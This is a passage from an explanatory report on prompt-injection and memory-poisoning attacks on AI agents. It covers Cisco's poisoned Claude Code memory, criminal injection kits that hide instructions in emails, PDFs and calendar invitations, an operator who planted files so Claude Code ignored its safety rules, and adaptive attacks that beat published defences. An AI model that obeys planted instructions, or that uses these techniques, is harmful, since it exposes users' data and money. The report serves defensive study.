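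The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context window. The planted notes therefore had much the same authority as the developer's instructions. In one test, the researchers asked the agent where to keep an API key, a password that programs use. It recommended putting the key directly in the source code, where anyone with access to the code could copy it, and gave no security warning. The bad advice continued in other projects and after the computer restarted.

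MemoryTrap differs from the email example because the attacker's code, not the model, wrote the notes. An attacker who can run code on someone's computer can already steal files directly, but the memory files also gave the attacker an influence over the advice the user received that would continue after the package was removed. Turning off the agent's memory would not have helped, because the script set the computer to turn it back on at each launch.

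Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing the user's memory files from the system prompt. Cisco reports that this greatly reduces the problem. Planted notes no longer have the authority of the system prompt, but an agent that uses its memory still has to read them. Anthropic also told Cisco that it regards scripts running under the user's account as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. Such vetting is hard when the agent proposes the installation.

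### When one agent relies on another

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco explains that one poisoned memory can reach other users and subagents, which handle parts of a task for another agent. Ordinary messages between agents can also spread an attack.

Suppose a company splits its purchasing among three agents. One researches suppliers on the web, another compares their offers, and a third places orders. The research agent cannot spend money and the ordering agent never reads a web page, so each looks fairly safe by itself. Hidden text on a supplier's website leads the research agent to report that the company has already vetted that supplier. The comparison agent accepts the report because it comes from inside the company and ranks the supplier first, and the ordering agent places the order.

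By the time the report reaches the second agent, it contains a false statement but no instruction that a filter could detect. Checking the sender's identity does not help either, because the research agent really did send the report. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI07 as the danger that unprotected messages let an attacker pretend to be one of the agents. Digital signatures can prevent this kind of spoofing.

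An attacker can also try to make the instructions spread. Shaikh and Montaruli cite work by Cohen and colleagues, who built a worm (a program or text that spreads by itself). Each generative AI application that processed the worm's text passed it to the next without anyone clicking on anything.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested attacks from one agent to another, but only in AG2, a framework in which agents can delegate tasks. Attacks of all kinds succeeded against AG2 4.6% of the time, the lowest rate of any framework they tested. That figure combines attacks between agents with other attacks, so it does not measure how often one compromised agent misleads another. The researchers attribute the low rate to restrictions in the part of AG2 that runs tool calls. AG2's developers did not design these restrictions as a defence against poisoned tools, but they can stop a harmful call regardless of which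 agent passed on the instruction.

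## How far attackers have turned to AI systems

Researchers staged most of the attacks on tools, memory and agents described so far, but criminals published the malicious skills on ClawHub. People who claim that attackers are turning to AI systems often count both kinds of attack together. Many also count attempts that may never have worked, and attacks in which criminals use AI against targets that aren't AI systems.

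### Demonstrations, attempts, harm and attacks that use AI

| Kind of evidence | Example | What could make the count rise |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' demonstrations | Four teams attack AI agents in July 2026 | More researchers looking for flaws, or more products that have them |
| Attempts in live use | Web pages with hidden instructions for AI | More people trying, or better detection |
| Attacks that caused harm | Criminals mining cryptocurrency on other people's AI servers | More victims, or more victims who notice and report |
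| Attacks that only use AI | Agents that automate break-ins | Better or cheaper tools for attackers, whatever they target |

Attempts and confirmed harm are the only direct evidence of what attackers are doing to AI systems, but demonstrations show what they could do. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four demonstrations that different research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. In one, the security firm Manifold Security attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser. The assistant waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could fake the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, because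 Claude would then read the material silently.

Constantin sees the same flaw behind all four attacks, one of which used poisoned memory. But the flaw in Claude for Chrome is easier to fix than prompt injection because ordinary code can distinguish real clicks from simulated ones. An attacker would also have to get a malicious extension into the user's browser first.

The number of demonstrations depends heavily on how hard researchers look. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, published a report on a new flaw every day. According to *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025), he had covered ten products by the middle of the month, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. His work alone would have sharply raised the number of flaws published that month.

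On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, tools that use AI agents to break into computer systems. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that, according to CISA, these frameworks do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they exploit. They let attackers work faster, pursue more organisations at once and try more ways in. The victim could be a hospital with no AI systems, so the alert is not evidence that attackers have turned to AI systems as targets.

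Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) describes a campaign in Mexico in which one operator used commercial AI to break into nine government agencies, running more than 5,000 automated commands. To make Claude Code ignore its safety rules, the operator put hacking instructions into a file that it reads at the start of every session. Although the instructions were planted, the agent was the operator's own, and the victims were the agencies.

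Some attacks both target AI systems and use them. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an agent that takes over other people's exposed AI models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen AI keys powering a hacking tool sold on criminal forums. Attackers who steal these keys compromise someone's AI account, then use AI to run scans against other targets. Bitsight also found a 67% rise in chatter about AI agents, but this measures interest rather than attacks.

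### Hidden instructions on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an academic study and one of the first large-scale searches for injected instructions. The researchers examined 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) and confirmed more than 15,300 injections on about 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Most of the injections were not attempts to steal anything.

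Of the injections, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the AI system reading them, nearly always with a request for gibberish. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, for example with instructions not to train on it. There were 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors, often with a request that any AI include a certain word in its reply. About 1,500 promoted a product, website or job candidate. Some injections had more than one purpose, so these figures add up to more than the total. Only 13 were requests for confidential information, of which nine were for the system's own standing instructions and four were for other secrets.

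Khodayari and colleagues conclude that the main conflict is between website owners and the companies that copy their content automatically. Just over half of the injections were in HTTP headers, information that a web server sends with a page but browsers do not display. A model never processes these headers if the agent's harness gives it only the text of the page.

The researchers also ran 5,200 tests on 13 models to see whether they would follow such instructions. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Models followed fewer instructions when they received the page with its structure intact. These rates are low, but an attacker can put the same text on thousands of pages.

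Google found that malicious injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. For the study, published in April 2026, its researchers searched the archive for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", had a Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand.

Google did not publish the number of injections behind the 32% rise. The number could have gone from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, which would mean very different things to someone running an agent. Most of the injections Google found were pranks, advertising, attempts to keep AI systems away, and experiments by individual website owners. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but Google thought the simple deletion commands were unlikely to work. It did not find significant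 numbers of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, gives a more alarming account based on pages encountered by the company's security products. It describes 12 live cases. One page was designed to make an agent buy a subscription, and another contained an instruction to delete a database. The most elaborate, an advertisement for "military glasses" that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve a scam. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real-world attempt of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an AI ad reviewer in actual use.

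Unit 42 classed 14.2% of the attackers' aims as data destruction. In the academic scan, only about 1% of injections tried to make an AI system run harmful commands. The samples and categories differ, and Unit 42 does not give the total behind its percentages. It also rates severity by what the attacker requests, because it can rarely see whether an attack succeeded, so a request to delete a database counts as critical even if it is unlikely to work.

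Some attackers clearly want money. Several of Unit 42's cases used payment links. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. Forcepoint, another security company, verified ten live cases aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing keys. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that Forcepoint published its work in the same week as Google.

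Accounts of this research sometimes greatly overstate its findings. AI News (2026), reporting on Google's study, claimed that public web pages are "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents. Google found pages containing instructions but did not report that any agent had obeyed them.

### The fivefold rise in live traffic

Web scans cover only openly published text, so they miss instructions that an attacker emails to one company. Examining the text that AI systems receive can reveal such attacks. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives the best-known figure based on such text. Detections of long malicious prompts by Check Point's AI security service rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. They approached 1% of observed prompts in May, so the March rate must have been around 0.2%. Detections of short malicious prompts stayed broadly flat.

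Check Point sees the difference as a sign that indirect injection is becoming an operational threat, because instructions hidden in documents and web pages usually arrive in long blocks of text. This is plausible, and the figure is a rate, so it would not rise just because customers sent more prompts.

Detections could also rise because customers sent different prompts. Check Point explains that prompts have grown longer as companies adopt agents, which add web pages, documents and tool output to the context window. If agents read more of the web while the number of malicious pages stayed the same, detections would rise without attackers doing anything new. Companies running agents would still have more injected text to deal with.

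False alarms could also account for some of the rise. Google's researchers found that most of their early matches were harmless, including security articles that quoted injected instructions as examples. If a detector flags 1% of all prompts and wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 200, about half of its detections are false. Check Point presents its finding without an error rate or the number of prompts and customers behind it, and three months is a short period for inferring a trend.

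| Who looked | At what | Period | What they counted | Out of how many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Web pages and server headers | Scan published in May 2026 | More than 15,300 injections on about 11,700 pages | 1.2 billion web addresses |
| Google | Monthly copies of the public web | November 2025 to February 2026 | A 32% rise in malicious injections, with no count | 2 to 3 billion pages a month |
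| Unit 42 | Pages seen by its security products | Published in March 2026 | 12 described cases, and percentages for attackers' aims | Not given |
| Check Point Research | Prompts seen by its AI security service | March to May 2026 | A fivefold rise in long malicious prompts, to nearly 1% | Not given |

The two security companies that reported the most alarming results were the ones that gave no denominator. Check Point cites the academic scan to support its claim that these attacks have moved to "routine use". That description is fair for hidden instructions in general, but not for data theft, which accounted for 13 of the injections in the scan.

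### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell tools for making these attacks. In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint described several that it had found on closed criminal forums. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, according to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, and the tools put hidden instructions into four kinds of content:

- **Emails.** The tool adds white text on a white background. The recipient sees an ordinary message, but an email agent processes the hidden text as well.
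- **PDF files.** One sample looked like a standard confidentiality agreement and contained an instruction to send every Excel file to a certain address. Antivirus scanners found nothing wrong with it, because the file contained no malicious code.
- **Calendar invitations.** The instructions appear as a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation entered the victim's calendar before the victim had accepted it. It told the agent to upload financial data and then delete the instructions.
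- **Web pages and advertisements.** One advertisement hid its text in the description of an image, which people rarely see. It asked the agent to find passwords in the user's files.

The tools are mainly for stealing data from companies whose agents read incoming material. They deliver the untrusted content, and the victim's agent must meet Willison's other two conditions. The calendar tool would also save the attacker a step, because an agent might process the agenda without the victim opening it. Criminals already send invitations with links to fake login pages, but those require the victim to follow the link.

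An advertisement on a criminal forum does not show that a tool works or that anyone has bought it. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDF samples, because of where it was in the file. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted that several of the techniques were still experimental when Proofpoint studied them, and that the company had not established that attackers were using them widely.

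Injection tools could sell well even if they work poorly, as earlier AI products for criminals did. Check Point describes a market for chatbots built for crime, such as WormGPT, that grew and then shrank as buyers found the products technically weak. WormGPT nonetheless had more than 19,000 paying customers, whose payment details leaked in a breach.

### Confirmed harm

Check Point's report comes closest to a list of attacks that did real damage to AI systems or their owners, although it gives no total. It includes GlassWorm, a worm that hides in extensions for programmers by using characters that are invisible on screen. GlassWorm spread into MCP packages across more than 150 repositories. The report also covers ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers took over unsecured clusters of computers running Ray, a system for AI workloads, and used them to mine cryptocurrency.

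In the third campaign, Bissa Scanner, attackers collected passwords and keys from more than 30,000 settings files that developers had accidentally left exposed online. Keys for AI services, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, were the most common. Criminals resell access to these services, a practice known as LLMjacking. The buyer saves money, and the provider records the buyer's activity under the legitimate customer's account.

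The agent Markovic describes, which takes over exposed models, is a fourth campaign. Two of the attacks on software builds also clearly qualify: the 2025 theft of credentials through Nx and the tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. That makes six well-documented campaigns. The malicious skills on ClawHub would be a seventh, but the researchers who found them counted skills, not victims. The true number is probably higher, since many organisations do not publish their losses.

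Exposure is much more common than confirmed damage. Check Point reports that a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, left roughly 300,000 servers open to leaks of prompts and keys. The security company GreyNoise recorded about 91,000 attack sessions probing AI installations in one quarter. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because a vulnerable server may never be attacked and most probes may find nothing.

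The confirmed cases mostly involve ordinary methods such as malware, stolen passwords and unprotected servers. Only the Nx malware is known to have worked by instructing victims' agents, and it was already running on the victims' computers. Google, Unit 42 and Proofpoint do not confirm any case in which text hidden in a web page, email or invitation led a deployed agent to give a stranger data or money.

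Two campaigns tried to influence real AI systems through text alone, though neither was a theft. Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in links labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a link would save a note in the assistant's memory that the company was a trusted source. Check Point, which reports this finding, notes that these were legitimate businesses trying to improve how AI systems recommended them.

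The other campaign was political. The Pravda network published an estimated 3.6 million articles on about 150 websites in 2024 to get pro-Russian claims into AI systems. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated those claims about a third of the time. This shows that the campaign affected widely used products, but the audit did not measure how often ordinary users receive such answers.

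### Whether attackers have shifted

Criminals attack AI systems, and the evidence is strongest for cases where the system, like any other computer, has something worth stealing, such as processing power or a paid account. Lai and Spring's argument that AI is a kind of software fits these cases well, because the systems' owners could have prevented many of them with ordinary measures such as putting passwords on servers and keeping keys out of public files.

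It is harder to show an increase in attacks that depend on misleading a model. Google and Check Point both measured a rise, and *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET found a large increase in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Because these results come from different sources and agree, they are unlikely to all be errors. But none of them separates growth in attacks from growth in AI use and detection, and ESET's count includes toolsets that are only suspicious.

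A few people who write injections can also change the totals considerably. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 standard wordings accounted for 95% of the injections in their scan, and the most common one appeared 3,504 times. If the person behind a popular wording added it to another thousand pages, the count would rise by about 6% without any new attackers.

Most of the companies publishing these figures sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Unit 42's article recommends several of its owner's products. That is a reason to ask what total each figure is drawn from, but not a reason to dismiss the findings. Proofpoint also sells security products, yet it reported that criminals had turned to AI systems less than many security leaders expected. Google, which has an interest in people trusting AI agents, found mostly crude attempts but expects their scale and sophistication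 to grow.

The measurements could also be too low. Google searched for well-known phrases, which a skilled attacker would avoid, so it was bound to find mostly crude attacks. The archive it searched leaves out most social media, and no web scan can reach private email. Victims may also notice nothing, as EchoLeak showed. In most of the AI-run break-ins that Check Point studied, the AI's role was exposed by the attacker's own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring rather than by anything the victim detected. The lack of confirmed thefts through hidden text is therefore only weak evidence that none have happened.

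The data do not support the claim that criminals are abandoning their usual targets for AI agents. Proofpoint suggests that they have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. A criminal who can already get a password with a fake login page gains little by targeting an agent that might ignore malicious instructions.

That calculation depends on what agents can do. Google argues that injection used to be difficult and unreliable, partly because AI systems often failed to carry out a malicious action even after an attacker misled them. More capable agents remove that obstacle, and attackers can use their own agents to write and send injected text cheaply. One theft worth $1,800 would pay for a year's use of an injection tool that costs $150 a month. If companies let agents read strangers' messages and make payments or open confidential files, criminals will have a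 good reason to target those agents even if most attempts fail.

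## Training and filtering models against injected instructions

Developers train models to ignore injected instructions and add filters to catch attacks that the training misses. David C considers these probabilistic controls worth adding but not enough to rely on. Their failure rates in published tests range from nearly 0% to 100%, and much of the difference comes from how hard the attacker in the test tries.

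### How the defences work

An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by their source. The developer's standing instructions usually come first, then the user's requests, and text from tools and documents comes last. The harness labels each piece of text with its source, and the developer trains the model on examples in which the sources conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the whole inbox. Training makes the model more likely to summarise the email and less likely to forward the inbox, but it cannot rule out forwarding, because the labels are tokens like the rest of the text.

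A model can also mistake who wrote a piece of text. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites research showing that a model may internally represent injected text as the user's own if the text imitates the user's style, even inside a tool's labels. It also describes Anthropic's finding that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted in. Pasted text has the user's label, although someone else may have written it.

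Adversarial training teaches a model to resist simulated attacks:

1. An attack program, often a language model itself, writes injections for practice tasks and gets a reward when one works. Searching for weaknesses like this is called red-teaming.
2. The developer collects the injections that worked.
3. The developer trains the agent on tasks that contain them. The agent either learns to copy what it did when the same task had no injection, or gets a reward for finishing the task without obeying the attacker.
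4. The attack program tries again on the new version.

Marking needs no training. The harness alters outside text before the model processes it, for example by adding special characters that show where the text came from. A related method repeats the user's request at the end of the context window, after the outside text.

Classifiers, such as the one that missed the EchoLeak email, can look for attacks at several points. An input classifier checks an email before the agent reads it, and an output classifier checks the agent's answer or tool call. The Frontier Model Forum also lists classifiers that examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

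Developers have to choose how strict to make a classifier, since a stricter one blocks more harmless text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Nassi, 2026) reports a classifier that cut attack success from 34.3% to 3.0% when set to allow false alarms on 5% of harmless texts. At that setting, an agent that receives 200 harmless emails a day would lose about ten of them.

Nassi's attacks also show that training can leave gaps. They used injected instructions that take effect only when a later condition is met. Existing classifiers performed poorly on these instructions, and a model trained to resist injection followed 11.8% of them, although it resisted every ordinary injection in the test. Classifiers did much better once Nassi retrained them on these attacks, but developers can't train on an attack until someone discovers it.

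### What AgentDojo measures

Many researchers test these defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. Its four suites contain 97 user tasks, which an agent carries out with simulated tools. To simulate an attack, the benchmark adds an instruction to the text a tool returns. *SIEVE* (2025) describes the four standard forms of this instruction: a plain command, a command with an added instruction to ignore earlier ones, an imitation of a system message, and a fake urgent note from the user.

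A program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Suppose the user asks when an invoice is due, and an email in the mailbox contains an instruction to forward a contract. If the agent gives the date and forwards the contract, it has completed the task, but the attack has also succeeded. If the agent stops working when it finds the suspicious email, the attack fails, but the user doesn't get the date.

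Researchers therefore need three figures, which *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share it completes when it is attacked. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An agent that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of 0% but would complete no tasks.

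AgentDojo's standard injected instructions are a weak test of a new model because they are fixed and public, while a real attacker whose first message fails can write a different one. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) observe in the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that such fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025.

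### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Their programs repeatedly proposed an attack, observed the result and revised the attack. More than 500 people also tried to break some of the defences in an online contest.

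Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's reported rate, for example, was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. In the team's own runs of fixed attacks, rates were as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Over 95% |
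| RPO | Adds a specially optimised instruction | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
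| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get forbidden material out of the model. The other ten defences address prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences, so the table does not show that PIGuard is the best.

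The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the programs that attacked classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, advantages that a criminal might lack. But the attack on MELON worked 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defence. Human contestants together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%.

Combining several classifiers did not stop the attacks either. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight agent defences, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. The result therefore does not depend on one team's methods.

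A defence can fail such a test and still stop many simpler attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) covers 19 models, 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios in 41,824 runs, or about one run per combination. Giving the model extra security instructions was the most effective single defence, though the effect on usefulness varied by model. Classifiers built to keep chatbots safe did poorly at detecting instructions hidden in an agent's environment. More capable models were not necessarily more resistant.

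### When more training attacks give a weaker defence

Defences fail against attacks they were not trained on, so a developer might train on more attacks. A November 2026 study by He and colleagues tested this with two red-teaming programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which attacked the same small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

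The researchers then trained copies of each model on one collection or the other. They tested the copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three kinds of attack that were not in the training data, and recorded the result for the most successful kind.

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reward | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
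| Llama-8B, trained by reward | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, trained by copying | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by copying | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large. The others are only one or two tasks, and for Llama-8B the two collections were almost the same size. The researchers compared two trained agents, so the finding doesn't show that training on attacks makes an agent worse than no training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

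He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. Rewarding an attack program for every success does nothing to steer it away from a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both programs had rewards or settings meant to encourage variety, but these responded to differences in wording, so a program could satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick.

To check for repetition, the researchers used a language model to sort the successful attacks by strategy, then measured how well these strategies accounted for a separate set of attacks. The score stopped improving early in training for both programs, so most of the later injections added little new. This supports the explanation but does not fully account for the result, because RL-Hammer's attacks were also repetitive and it still produced the better defence.

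In a second case cited by Damianakis and Psounis, adding attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

PIPETTE, the remedy He and colleagues propose, gives the attack program an extra reward when a successful injection uses a new strategy. Attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times then succeeded on at most four of the 40 tasks, on the three small models tested this way.

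PIPETTE also avoided much of the usual loss of usefulness. Without an attack, Qwen3-4B completed 62% of AgentDojo's tasks before PIPETTE's training and 65% after it. Training by copying on the earlier collections had cut Llama-8B's completion rate from 40% to about 16%. He and colleagues suggest that such agents may learn to abandon a task whenever a text contains what looks like a command.

### Recent models under repeated attack

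The companies that make the leading models train them far more extensively than these small ones. Kurakin and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, along with older and competing models, in November 2026. They built 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make the agent perform one harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. In their example, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker injects an instruction to record a set of vital signs.

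The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. When Argon was both attacker and target, the group broke 13% of the scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320.

| Model under attack | Test | Attempts allowed | Share of tasks or scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues | 150; 320 | 13%; 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Kurakin and colleagues | 150; 320 | 66%; 90% |
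| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kurakin and colleagues | 320 | 99% each |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 1; 64 | 2%; 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 1; 64 | 0.5%; 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, operating a computer | Anthropic | 1; unlimited | 8%; 50% |

The figures for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 come from *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test on 1,024 web tasks. The figures for the older Sonnet 4.6 are Anthropic's own, as reported by manveerc in *The Prompt Injection Problem*. In October 2026, OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 97.13% for resisting indirect injection and 99.99% for resisting direct injection, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

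Argon's 34% and Sonnet 4.6's 50% do not show that Argon is safer, because the test conditions differed. Google turned off the defences outside its models for this test, while Anthropic had all of its safeguards on. The number of attempts and the attackers' goals also differed. Google's harmless goals may make a model look weaker than it would against a malicious request, which it might reject for other reasons. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model follows the wrong source, and point out that an attacker could combine several harmless steps into a harmful one.

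Results change greatly even for one model when a single condition changes:

- **The attacker.** Within 150 attempts, the older Gemini 3.6 Flash broke 24% of the scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Argon broke 66%.
- **The goal.** In the *BrowseSafe++* test, attackers could make Sonnet 5 give a false or unwanted answer in 41% of tasks, but could make it change something in only 8%.
- **The setting.** Anthropic's rate for Sonnet 4.6 was 8% for a single attempt when the model operated a computer, and 0% when it wrote code.

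An attack program may also work better against some models than others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan, which replays 85 recorded agent sessions and lets a program called Shade insert an injection. Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so other models may look safer than they are, and the report warns readers to compare models with caution.

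Comparisons within one test are more reliable. Argon resisted the same attackers much better than Google's earlier models did, so developers are making progress. Kurakin and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but that figure alone could make the problem seem closer to solved than it is.

### From one attempt to many

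A simple formula shows why the number of attempts matters so much. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers that to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts raise it to 63% again. If GPT-6 Sol's score meant that 2.87% of single, independent attempts succeeded, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts.

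Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's predictions can be too high or too low. In the *BrowseSafe++* test, the original injections worked on 2.05% of tasks against Sonnet 5. The formula predicts that 64 attempts would break 73% of tasks, but attackers broke only 31%. Against GPT-5.5, the first attempt worked on 0.49% of tasks. The formula predicts 27% after 64 attempts, but attackers broke 65%.

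The formula overestimates the risk when some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune and attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts per task would break only 43% of the tasks, and no number of attempts could break more than half. Sonnet 4.6 shows a similar pattern. If each attempt independently had an 8% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would pass 50% by the ninth attempt and approach 100% soon afterwards, but the success rate with unlimited attempts was no higher than 50%.

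The formula underestimates the risk when attackers learn from their failures, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. This probably explains the GPT-5.5 result, since those attackers revised each injection in response to what the agent did.

Attacks on different victims are not independent. In the *BrowseSafe++* test, attackers working on each model separately broke 28% of the tasks on all seven models. If a thousand people use the same agent, an injection that works on one of them is likely to work on many others. At a 1% success rate, most injections might therefore work on nobody and an occasional one might work on hundreds, rather than each working on about ten people.

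A low success rate still prevents much of the harm casual attackers would do. Someone who hides a command on a web page usually doesn't know what task an agent will be doing when it reads the page, and may never learn whether the command worked. Damianakis and Psounis add that each failed attempt gives the victim another chance to notice. Khodayari and colleagues found in a web scan that most of these attackers also copy one another's wording. Developers can train a model to resist common wordings, and the original injections in the *BrowseSafe++* test worked on at most 4% of tasks for any model.

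A determined attacker can avoid these obstacles by practising. Anyone can open an account with a widely sold assistant, send injections to their own mailbox until one works, and then send only that one to the victim, whose company would not see the failed attempts.

Attackers also get more from this practice when they use better AI models. In attacks on Argon, the three older Gemini models broke none of the scenarios within 150 attempts, while Argon itself broke 13%. Kurakin and colleagues expect attackers to improve along with the models they use, and conclude that developers should not rely on training alone.

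## Agent designs that limit what injected text can cause

Training makes injections fail more often, but an attacker can keep trying until one works. A designer can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and build the agent so that obeying does little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. This includes what the agent displays, since a link or image in an answer can leak data, as happened in EchoLeak.

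Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so they describe six narrower designs. Each restricts the tasks an agent can do so that its protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

- **Action selector.** The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the result. A shop's chatbot could give customers a link to their last order or send them to the page for changing a password. Text in the order records cannot mislead the model, because the model never reads it. For the same reason, the chatbot cannot summarise an order.
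- **Plan then execute.** The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user wants today's schedule sent to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email that one address. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it cannot add a recipient or another action. The agent cannot do a task whose next step depends on what it finds, such as dealing with whatever is most urgent in the inbox.
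- **Map-reduce.** A separate copy of the model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. An agent collecting this month's invoices would use one copy per file to check whether the file is an invoice, then email the ones marked yes. A malicious file can get itself included but cannot affect how the agent treats the others. The pattern does not suit tasks that involve reading documents together, such as finding contradictions between two contracts.
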